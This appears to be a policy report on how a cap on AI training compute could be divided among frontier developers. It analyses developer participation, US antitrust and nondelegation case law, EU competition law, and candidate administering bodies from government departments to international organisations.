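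The subjects were students playing for small sums, and a professional regulator should be better at discounting biased advice. Later experiments also found benefits from disclosure. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict more often avoided it if they would have to disclose it. That helps with an expert's shares or consulting fees, which she can give up, but not with an employee's salary. Disclosure would also add no information in that case, because everyone would already know that A's representative worked for A.

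### Five ways to hear from developers

The table grades five degrees of participation for a body that divides a fixed cap among a few developers.

| Option | Main benefit | Main danger | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting majority | Rules that developers find workable | They can block E and loosen definitions | Very poor |
| Voting minority | Developers share responsibility for decisions | A united group needs few public allies | Poor |
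| Non-voting seat | Quick corrections during meetings | Access to rivals' secrets and private persuasion | Fair |
| Advisory panel | Discussion of technical rules without access to claims | Large developers may dominate it | Good |
| Written evidence only | A record that rivals and the public can check | Slow exchanges and selective evidence | Good for individual quotas |

Developers should not have a majority of the votes, because they could use it to keep out a newcomer such as E. Constitutional limits on private regulators might also rule out a majority in the United States. If developers had a minority of the votes, those votes would matter most where developers agree, since they would largely cancel out elsewhere. With four developers and five public members, for example, the developers would need only one public member's vote to keep E out.

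The choice among the other three depends on what is being decided. For a conversion rate or a definition of research, an advisory panel could discuss a draft in public and the body could answer the panel's objections. Start-ups, chip designers and independent researchers should sit on the panel too, since the four developers might all accept a definition that hurts E. For a single developer's quota, written evidence is safer because the body can keep the developer's secrets from rivals and require data to support each claim. The developer should also be able to correct errors before the decision is final.

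A non-voting seat would be useful mainly in the first year or two, if the body couldn't hire enough engineers of its own. Developers could then lend engineers for technical sessions, but staff wouldn't show them individual claims or planned training runs. The law should set an end date for this arrangement, because a body that relies on borrowed engineers has less reason to train its own.

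## What the law allows when competitors help to divide a cap

Some ways of letting developers help divide the cap may be illegal, even if their engineers would be useful. Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to, and the US Constitution limits how much power Congress may give private companies. No court has ruled on compute quotas, so any legal analysis has to draw analogies from the leading cases, which concern engineers, dentists, coal mines and racehorses.

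### Why a quota pact looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", which courts take to mean unreasonable restraints. The standard example is a cartel whose members produce less so they can charge more. A cartel has to set a total, divide it among its members, measure what each one produces and punish cheating, and a compute cap creates the same four tasks.

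Suppose developers A, B, C and D sign a pact that limits their research to 300,000 H100-equivalents and divides that total in proportion to their fleets. The purpose of the pact is to delay better models, which customers pay for. That weakens a defence the developers could argue, that they have limited only an input because they can still set their own prices and have more chips left for customers. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American car makers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. They settled without a trial, so the case set no precedent, but it shows that prosecutors were willing to treat a joint slowdown in research as a restraint of trade.

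Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. He examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little risk. If they all sign a pact, a court could treat the pact as a plain agreement to cut output. Separate contracts with a shared auditor carry a risk between these two, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's products.

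Quotas that add up to a fixed total would tie the companies together even more closely. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for defecting, would also prove to a court that an agreement exists.

### Per se illegality and the rule of reason

Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, which means the court won't consider a justification once the plaintiff proves the agreement exists. Price-fixing and plain output restrictions are in this group, and they can also lead to criminal charges, with up to ten years in prison for an executive. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show substantial harm to competition, the defendants can respond by showing that the agreement benefits competition, and the plaintiff can then show that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the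 same benefit.

The choice of test usually decides the case, because the plaintiff has to show harm to competition under the rule of reason but not under the per se rule. The law professor Michael Carrier found that about 97 per cent of the rule-of-reason cases that courts decided between 1999 and 2009 failed at the first step because the plaintiff couldn't show this harm.

The law firm Holland & Knight doubts that even a compelling safety justification would save an agreement that a court had classed as a naked restraint, meaning one whose only purpose is to restrict output. It cites a 1990 Supreme Court case about lawyers in Washington, DC, who defended poor clients and jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court accepted that their cause might be good but still held the boycott illegal per se. The firm thinks a court would view rivals more favorably if they invested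 jointly in safety research while each set its own development schedule, whereas a quota pact would have them jointly limit development.

The two analyses agree that a formal pact is risky, but they differ on how much the rule of reason would help. Holland & Knight calls the choice of test "outcome-determinative". Felstead thinks developers could persuade a court to apply the rule of reason and still lose the case. He relies on a 1978 decision about a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead does leave some room for AI, since a disaster would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. He thinks a court might be more lenient towards monitored pauses triggered by a failed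 test.

His caution seems justified for quotas. Under the rule of reason, courts look for a benefit to competition, but the benefit of pacing is a lower risk of disaster. The point isn't settled, though, because in 1993 an appeals court told a trial judge to weigh the social benefits of an agreement among elite universities on financial aid.

Even developers who expected to win might not want to take the risk, because successful private plaintiffs receive three times their losses. Suppose a jury found that the pact had cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year. The loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from A alone.

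### Shelters in existing law

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their venture also pay only single damages, which in the example would reduce the award to $120 million. But the Act's definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict the members' other research, and a quota on capabilities research is such an agreement. The Act could protect a laboratory in which the four developers studied safety together, but probably not a promise to use fewer chips everywhere else.

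Competitors may also lobby together. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railways hadn't broken the Sherman Act by campaigning jointly for laws that hurt truckers. Developers can therefore ask Congress for a cap, even one that favours them, but they can't start dividing compute among themselves while they wait.

Informal encouragement from officials gives little protection. In a 1940 case, oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price argued that the government had known about it. The Supreme Court said that even tacit approval from officials would not have made the scheme legal. If White House staff merely chaired a meeting at which A, B, C and D settled their quotas, the agreement could still be challenged.

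The Defense Production Act offers a more formal kind of mediation by letting the president approve voluntary agreements among companies to deal with a threat to national defence. Companies that act within an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the act this way in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. This use of the act is untested for slowing research, and it needs a president who wants a slowdown. Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

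### What developers asked for and what officials answered

American antitrust agencies were already reconsidering their advice to competitors before the developers asked for help. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones on 23 February 2026, as the American Action Forum describes. The research centre ICLE recommended a safe harbour for research collaborations with up to 25 per cent of the market, which would not cover the leading developers together because their combined share is far larger. In April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he wanted America to be a giant in AI but didn't want companies to break the rules on collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

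In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Read literally, such a waiver would let the companies talk but not agree on quotas. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that there was no need to wait for an exemption. Other requests went further. Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) on an attempt in Congress that began before the essay drew attention to the issue. In October, Koenig reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown.

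Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said on 15 September that, in his personal opinion, everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that a few companies with aligned commercial interests shouldn't write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

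Other officials were more welcoming, but they didn't think an exemption was necessary. Stanley Woodward, who by then headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited any frontier developer with a concern to discuss it, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who had run the division under President Biden, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement that allows competitors to share technical information about cyber threats. The statement is a good precedent for warning a rival about a dangerous flaw in a model, but a poor one for quotas, because it distinguishes technical data from sensitive information about output and plans, and a body that divides a cap would need both.

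A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The letter doesn't bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. On 18 September four subscribers became the first to sue, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow down. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they base their case on the companies' public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

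Those statements alone seem to be weak evidence of a binding deal, since companies can agree in public that development should slow without promising to slow it. OpenAI's confirmation that it had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks may help the plaintiffs more, depending on what the companies discussed. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, as Mathur-Ashton reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (2026). The ruling was procedural and doesn't settle whether there was an agreement.

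As of early December 2026, there were no reports that Congress had passed an exemption. Felstead considers a binding statute the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a legal limit isn't conspiring with anyone. Anthropic took a step in that direction in October with a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model. By CNA's account, the bill would stop individual models, so it wouldn't create quotas or let competitors agree on them.

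Congress could instead exempt an agreement subject to conditions, as it did for the universities. In 1994 it let them coordinate on financial aid if they ignored applicants' finances when deciding whom to admit. Students later sued 17 universities, claiming that some had broken this condition, and by early 2024 ten had agreed to pay a total of $284 million without admitting wrongdoing. The exemption expired in 2022. A compute exemption could likewise withdraw protection from a developer that broke its conditions, for instance by helping to exclude newcomers.

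### Public boards that competitors control

An official title doesn't necessarily protect competitors who regulate their own market. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists elected by other dentists. When people who weren't dentists began to whiten teeth at lower prices, the board sent at least 47 letters telling them and their suppliers to stop. The FTC took action, and the board claimed the antitrust immunity that states have when they restrict competition themselves.

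In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected a state dental board's claim to antitrust immunity. If active market participants control a state board, it has immunity only when state law clearly expresses a policy of restricting competition and the state actively supervises the board. The supervisor must review the substance of each decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not take part in the market. Having the power to supervise isn't enough if the state doesn't use it. The Court reasoned that people with a stake in a market may not notice when their own interests are guiding them, so it didn't need to find that the dentists had acted in bad faith.

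Suppose California created a compute board with four developers and three public members. The developers would control it, and the state would have to review its quotas. Adding two public members would end the developers' majority but perhaps not their control, because FTC staff guidance from 2015 treats a minority with a veto as being in control. If the nine-member board needed a two-thirds vote to act, the four developers could block any decision. The guidance also treats professionals who suspend their practice to serve on a board as market participants, so an engineer on leave from A would probably count as one.

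### Giving private companies power over their rivals

The dental case concerns state bodies. If Congress let private companies divide the cap, their rivals could object under the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits the government's power to let private parties regulate others. The leading case, *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), concerned a law that let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal and the representatives of most miners agree on maximum working hours that would bind the whole industry. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the companies in control had interests opposed to those of their competitors. A and B own 70 per cent of the four developers' chips, so a similar rule would let them impose quotas on C and D.

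Congress then passed a new coal law under which boards of producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld it in 1940 because the producers were subordinate to the commission. Most later disputes have been about how much control the government must actually have over the private parties.

Amtrak, the US passenger railway, runs most of its trains on tracks that belong to freight railways. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and a federal agency to write punctuality standards together, with an arbitrator to settle disagreements. The freight railways objected that Amtrak would be regulating companies it competed with for track. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak counted as part of the government for this purpose. A year later an appeals court still struck down the arrangement, ruling that a self-interested body may not regulate its competitors.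 In 2018 the same court removed the arbitrator and upheld the rest, since Amtrak could no longer get a standard adopted without the agency's consent. Even a state-owned AI developer could face the same objection if it had power over its rivals' quotas.

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority is a closer match for a private compute body. It is a private organisation that writes and enforces national rules for racing, and five of its nine directors come from outside the industry. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found its powers unconstitutional because the FTC could approve or reject its rules but not change them. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC the power to change them. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits accepted the new arrangement, but in 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted only the Authority's rule-making. It held that a private body couldn't investigate and punish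 people if the FTC reviewed its decisions only afterwards. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the Fifth and Eighth Circuit decisions and told both courts to reconsider. Anyone drafting a compute law would have to check their later rulings before letting a private body enforce quotas.

The Supreme Court wanted them to take account of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided a few days earlier. The case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. A private company, with directors from the telephone industry and other interested groups, estimates how much money the fund will need. The communications regulator, the FCC, uses the estimate to set what phone companies pay. The Court held by six votes to three that the company was only an adviser, because the FCC appoints its directors, approves its budget, can revise its estimates and hears appeals against its decisions.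 An estimate takes effect automatically if the FCC does nothing for 14 days, but this didn't change the Court's conclusion.

This is good news for designs in which industry experts advise an agency, but the company's task is easier than dividing a cap. Estimating next quarter's spending is mostly arithmetic, and the company may not make policy. Setting a conversion rate for chips takes more judgement and would put some competitors at a disadvantage.

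### Applying the cases to three designs

| Design | Antitrust | Power over rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Pact among developers | Probably illegal without an exemption | Unconstitutional if the law let the pact bind outsiders |
| Private body under agency approval | Needs clear protection in the statute | Probably lawful if the agency can rewrite rules and review penalties |
| Public agency with industry advisers | Agency decisions are protected, but side deals between advisers are not | Lawful as long as the agency makes the decisions |

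An exemption could solve a pact's antitrust problem, but it wouldn't let Congress give companies A and B power over C, D or start-up E. A pact that bound only the companies that signed it would avoid the constitutional objection, but every other company could still exceed the cap.

If the body is private, a court might infer from the agency's supervision that it is exempt from antitrust law, as courts have sometimes done for stock exchanges. Courts do this reluctantly, so an explicit exemption from Congress would be safer. The exemption should not protect members who manipulate the body's votes. In 1988 the Supreme Court denied antitrust immunity to makers of steel electrical conduit who had recruited 230 people to join a private standards association and vote against plastic conduit, which lost by 394 votes to 390.

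In 2024 an appeals court temporarily barred FINRA, the private body that regulates brokers, from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. A private body that divided the cap could do damage comparable to an expulsion by cutting a developer's quota in the middle of a training run, so the agency overseeing it should review such a cut before it takes effect.

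The agency would also need to be more active than the FCC if a state created the body and developers controlled it. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that states hadn't actively supervised title insurers' joint prices, which took effect unless an official objected. Approval by silence can therefore be constitutional and still leave a state-created body without antitrust immunity.

A public agency with industry advisers carries the least legal risk. The federal government isn't subject to the Sherman Act, and developers may jointly recommend a formula to it, but they can't legally agree among themselves to follow that formula regardless of whether the agency adopts it. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires balanced membership and open meetings, which would make such deals harder to hide, although panels can close a meeting to protect trade secrets. Letting the advisers vote on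 the final quotas would weaken the case for the design's legality, because they would no longer be only advising.

### European competition law

A US exemption wouldn't protect developers from European competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A compute pact could fall under three of these four categories. The article would apply to American companies if the pact affected the European market, and fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

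In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. Unlike the car makers, who held back a technology that would have reduced harm, AI developers would claim to be holding back one that causes it. That difference could matter for an exemption under Article 101(3), which requires an agreement to bring economic or technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only indispensable restrictions and leave substantial competition in place. Developers could count safer products as progress, but the last condition would be hard to meet if every leading company had joined.

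Italy created a body made up mostly of representatives of hauliers and their customers, and let it set minimum costs for road transport. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that this broke competition law, because Italian law didn't give the body precise public-interest criteria to follow and the state hadn't kept effective control over its decisions.

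## Who could administer the quotas

A public agency that makes the decisions itself, with developers only advising it, runs the least legal risk. But governments also buy AI, own shares in chip makers and collect money from chip sales, so a government agency would have conflicts of interest too. The main alternatives are an independent commission, an industry body, a private nonprofit under contract and an international organisation. Any of them would take over part of the work of allocating computing power, which a few companies now do privately.

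### How companies ration compute today

In early 2024, when Nvidia couldn't make enough H100 chips, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that the company tried to allocate them fairly and to avoid sending them to customers whose data centres weren't ready. Later that year, Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison said that he and Elon Musk had begged Huang for more chips at a dinner. Nvidia publishes no formula for these decisions. A customer that gets fewer chips than it wanted has no one to appeal to, though it could sue under antitrust law.

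Nvidia also owns stakes in some of its customers. In 2023 it invested in CoreWeave, a cloud company that became one of the first to offer H100s. In 2025 it agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. That September, when Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, it promised to treat every customer as a top priority, whether or not it owned a stake in them. Outsiders can't check that promise because the order books are secret. CoreWeave may have received chips early because its data centres were ready, or because Nvidia wanted an alternative to the big cloud companies, which design chips that compete with Nvidia's.

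Cloud companies have to divide their chips between their customers and their own projects. In January 2026 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that growth in its cloud business would have been above 40 per cent, instead of 39, if she had given it all the chips that had arrived in the previous two quarters. Microsoft had used some of them for its own AI products and research. Google competes with Anthropic but has promised it access to up to a million Google chips, and owned about 14 per cent of the company, according to court papers reported in 2025. In January 2025 FTC staff warned that such partnerships could affect other developers' access to compute.

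A cap wouldn't end private rationing, because a developer with a quota would still have to get the chips from a supplier. Suppose developer D has a quota of 30,000 H100-equivalents but rents its chips from a cloud company that owns part of A. If the cloud company offers D only 20,000, the administering body will see that a third of the quota is unused and may conclude that D doesn't need it. The body would need the power to find out why, and perhaps to make cloud companies offer capacity on equal terms. The GAIN AI Act, which Congress considered in 2025, would have made chip makers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill.

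### Five candidates compared

The table shows how each kind of body usually works. The first two rows follow American practice.

| | Who appoints its leaders | Who pays | Who hears appeals | What it knows | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government department | The president, with the Senate's consent | Taxpayers | Courts | What it can demand and has the staff to understand | Rewards friends and punishes critics |
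| Independent commission | The president and Senate, for fixed terms | Taxpayers, or fees set by law | Its own hearing boards, then courts | The same, with more continuity | Vacancies, deadlock or presidential control |
| Industry body | Member companies, often with some outsiders | Member companies | A supervising agency, if there is one | The most about current systems | Protects members from newcomers |
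| Nonprofit under contract | Its own board, within the contract's terms | The government or users | The agency that signed the contract | What the contract lets it see | Becomes too hard to replace |
| International organisation | Member governments | Member governments | Often nobody with binding power | What governments report | Deadlock, or rule by the strongest |

### A government department and its interests

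A department could start quickly because it already has staff, a budget and legal powers. The US Commerce Department licenses chip exports and contains the AI testing centre CAISI. Voters can also hold a president responsible for what a department does. Developers could normally challenge its quotas in court. But Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from that kind of challenge, so a compute law that simply extended the export rules would leave developers with little recourse.

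The government is an important customer of the companies it would regulate. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures against Anthropic as likely retaliation for its public statements, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

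If the same administration had been setting quotas, it could have cut Anthropic's. It could also have changed a conversion rate in a way that hurt Anthropic, which would have been much harder to challenge as retaliation than an open ban.

The government has been a shareholder in Intel since August 2025, when it took about 433 million shares, nearly 10 per cent of the company. Each one-dollar rise in Intel's share price adds about $433 million to the value of that stake. Intel sells AI chips and wants to manufacture other companies' designs, so it would benefit from a loose cap and from a conversion rate that favoured the chips it makes. Although the money is trivial next to the federal budget, an administration that has presented the stake as a good deal for taxpayers has a political reason to want the price to rise.

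Chip sales also bring the government revenue. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15 per cent of what they earned from certain chips sold to China. In December Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200 in return for 25 per cent, which officials arranged to collect as a tariff when the chips passed through the United States. If an H200 sells for about $30,000, that is $7,500 a chip, or $6.75 billion for 900,000 chips, roughly the number of AI chips officials approved for China in six months. The government can't have received much of this money, because China let in few of the chips. Even so, the arrangement rewards the government for approving exports, and a similar levy on domestic sales would reward it for raising a cap.

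Political donations make it harder to trust quotas set by the president's appointees. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a fund that supports Trump. In 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. A rival could suspect a favour even if neither donor had asked for one. Trump has also staked his political capital on the industry's success, according to an Associated Press report on KSL, and has warned voters not to "kill the Golden Goose".

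Officials have already intervened without settled rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that fears of cyberattacks had forced them into "improvised regulation" twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* described the shutdown of Fable 5 as proof that Washington could switch off the most powerful models overnight. Such speed is valuable in an emergency but less useful for dividing a cap, because developers have to plan training runs months ahead and would want to know the rules first.

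### An independent commission

Legislators create commissions partly to keep decisions away from such pressures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has five members with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Fees from the companies it licenses cover most of its budget. Its own hearing boards handle many disputes, and the losing side can appeal to a federal court of appeals. A compute commission could copy most of this, as long as its fees didn't rise with the number of permits it issued.

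Fixed terms protect members only if the president can't dismiss them early. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners without citing any of the causes the law requires for removal. In September the Supreme Court let him keep one of them out of office while it considered her case. He had also ordered independent agencies to submit their major rules to the White House for review. Designers of a US compute commission would be unwise to rely on fixed terms alone.

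The FTC also shows how a commission's duties can conflict. KSL reported that Trump appointed its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, to a new "Super Intelligence Force" that he said would keep the United States dominant in AI. The FTC had recently disclosed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers. Ferguson has a conflict of obligation even if he owns no shares in these companies, because a finding against the leading developers could slow the industry he is supposed to promote.

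Commissions can also be left with too few members to act. After Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board spent most of the year with too few members to decide cases. If this happened to a compute commission, the old quotas would probably stay in force, and developers that did well under them would have a reason to lobby senators against confirming new members. The law could remove that reason by requiring the commission's staff to keep applying the published formula to new data.

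### The industry bodies proposed in 2026

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modeled on FINRA, which regulates brokers. Industry would probably provide most of the money to attract technical experts and pay for large-scale testing. At first, developers would voluntarily share new models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States.

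The body would choose the benchmarks used to decide which models count as frontier models, and developers of weaker models would be exempt. TechCentral describes the body's board as majority-independent, but Hassabis promises in his essay only that it would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, which leaves open who would have the most votes.

The idea quickly won support from the companies it would regulate. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI praised it (Fortune, 2026), and Musk called it a good starting point. Amodei instead wanted a federal agency that could block unsafe models. Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal modeled on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, AI policy experts writing for the Council on Foreign Relations. The companies could agree easily because testing would impose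 similar burdens on all of them, but they would find it much harder to agree on a body that could move 10,000 chips from one of them to another.

By September, three of the companies were planning a standards body without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the body's tentative name and reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

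In a Chinese summary of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the financial journalist 李 attributes the delay to public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it did more. The authority they planned would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and certify auditors. The planners hadn't decided whether it would test models itself, and some doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models alone.

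The plan already raises conflicts of interest. The reported list of possible scientific advisers includes Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI, although the planners hadn't approached everyone on the list. The authority would also decide which models it covers. 李 reports that the planners expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, and that some people in the industry feared the authority would become a barrier to competitors. A company left out has less work to do, but could have no say in standards that later apply to it.

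The White House accord of 29 September goes less far, because it relies on companies to check themselves. It is 308 words long, and KSL reports that the administration hasn't explained how it will monitor compliance. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law". Sarah Myers West, a former FTC adviser on AI, pointed out that it lacks specific guidelines for testing and transparency, which companies' voluntary commitments under President Biden included.

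None of the three plans, as reported, includes power over how much compute a developer uses. Hassabis mentions compute only as something the standards body would need for its tests. He would let the body coordinate a slowdown "if deemed necessary", which could lead to quotas, but he doesn't describe how. The reported tasks of the companies' authority don't include limiting compute, and it has announced no enforcement powers. Accounts of the accord don't mention a compute limit either.

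An industry body could still draw on its members' knowledge, and Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) notes that Musk suggested letting rival developers test one another's models. The main problem is the lack of public oversight. A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to an internal council, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a federal court. The companies' planned authority has no equivalent of the Commission, so a developer unhappy with its quota would have to sue. Dividing a cap without a public supervisor would also expose the members to the antitrust and constitutional challenges that a cartel faces.

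### A nonprofit under contract

A government can also hire a private organisation that doesn't compete in the market. The closest existing example is the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a nonprofit that has worked under a federal contract since 1986 to match donated organs in the United States with patients. Most of the money comes from fees that hospitals pay to put patients on the waiting list. Transplant doctors help write the rules. The health secretary can review any rule and must approve it before the government can enforce it.

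Changes to the organ rules can cause disputes among hospitals, much as changes to the quotas would among developers. For many years, a donated liver usually went first to patients in the same local area or region. In 2018 the network approved a system based on distance from the donor's hospital, so that a sicker patient farther away could come first. Hospitals and patients, many of them in the South and Midwest, sued because they expected to lose livers to cities elsewhere. The new system took effect in 2020 after a judge refused to stop it. It moved organs from some hospitals to others, although the rule didn't mention any hospital by name.

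UNOS also shows how a contractor can become hard to replace. It was the only organisation to hold the main contract until Congress changed the law in 2023 to let the government divide the work among several contractors. Critics had complained for years about outdated technology and weak oversight, but a threat not to renew the contract wasn't very credible while nobody else knew how to run the system. UNOS and the national network also shared a board, so the same people ran the contractor and supervised it. Officials have since separated the two boards.

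A nonprofit contracted to administer the quotas would need access to developers' secrets, and it might lose expert staff to companies that could pay more. To avoid depending on the nonprofit, the government could own the software and data, and give a second organisation a small part of the work so that the second organisation could take over. That would cost more and duplicate some work. The contract would also have to protect the nonprofit from political pressure, because an official who could cancel the contract at any time would have as much influence over quotas as the head of a department.

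### An international organisation

A national cap can't stop a developer in another country from getting ahead. An international body could limit developers in both countries, but governments would first have to divide the total computing power among themselves.

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project imagines a group of governments called the Consortium. Each government can see how the others use their compute, and the United States and China can each destroy the other's compute, but would lose their own by doing so. The Consortium generally bans practices that a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe. In an example set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while in use. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China agrees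 to a ban that covers both countries.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the deal is incomplete because it has detailed rules for monitoring and destroying compute but almost none for settling disagreements. The essay compares it with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures exist to keep the stronger country from always getting its way. It also doubts that the missing rules are an oversight, because any tie-breaking procedure that suited the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and neither would want to give other nations the deciding vote.

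One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well. The author asked the critic to propose something better than power politics, and argued that openness about research and the mutual threat would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise in each case. The critic answered that governments would be reluctant to sign the deal. Radar can show whether a country has launched missiles, but experts would have to argue about whether an AI project had become dangerous, so each side would fear that the other might destroy its compute for an unrelated reason.

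The reply is reasonable if the choice is between a loose agreement and none. But the objection is stronger for quotas than for bans. The two presidents in the example could agree to ban the same practice, whereas every chip in one country's quota has to come out of someone else's.

One way to understand "bargaining clout" is through a standard model by the mathematician John Nash, in which two sides split equally whatever an agreement would add to what they would have if talks failed. Suppose the United States and China are dividing 300,000 H100-equivalents and would both have nothing without a deal. Each gets 150,000. Now suppose that if talks failed, the United States would also lose the equivalent of 100,000, because its economy depends more on AI. Avoiding that loss raises the total gain from an agreement to 400,000, or 200,000 for each side. The United States' share of the gain includes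 the 100,000 loss it avoids, so its quota is only 100,000, while China's is 200,000. The country with more to lose gets less compute, regardless of which one is more careful.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets out an explicit voting rule for an organisation that the United States and eight allies would found to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Members would vote according to their shares of ownership. The United States would have 52 per cent, the other founders 15 per cent between them, and countries in good standing 10 per cent. Other members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. The author describes the design as work in progress and doubts many of its specifics.

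Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone with its 52 per cent of the votes. Major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. If everyone voted, the nine founders would have 67 per cent, just enough to pass a major decision without other countries. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and those shares dropped out of the count, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. It could then pass a major decision with only the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

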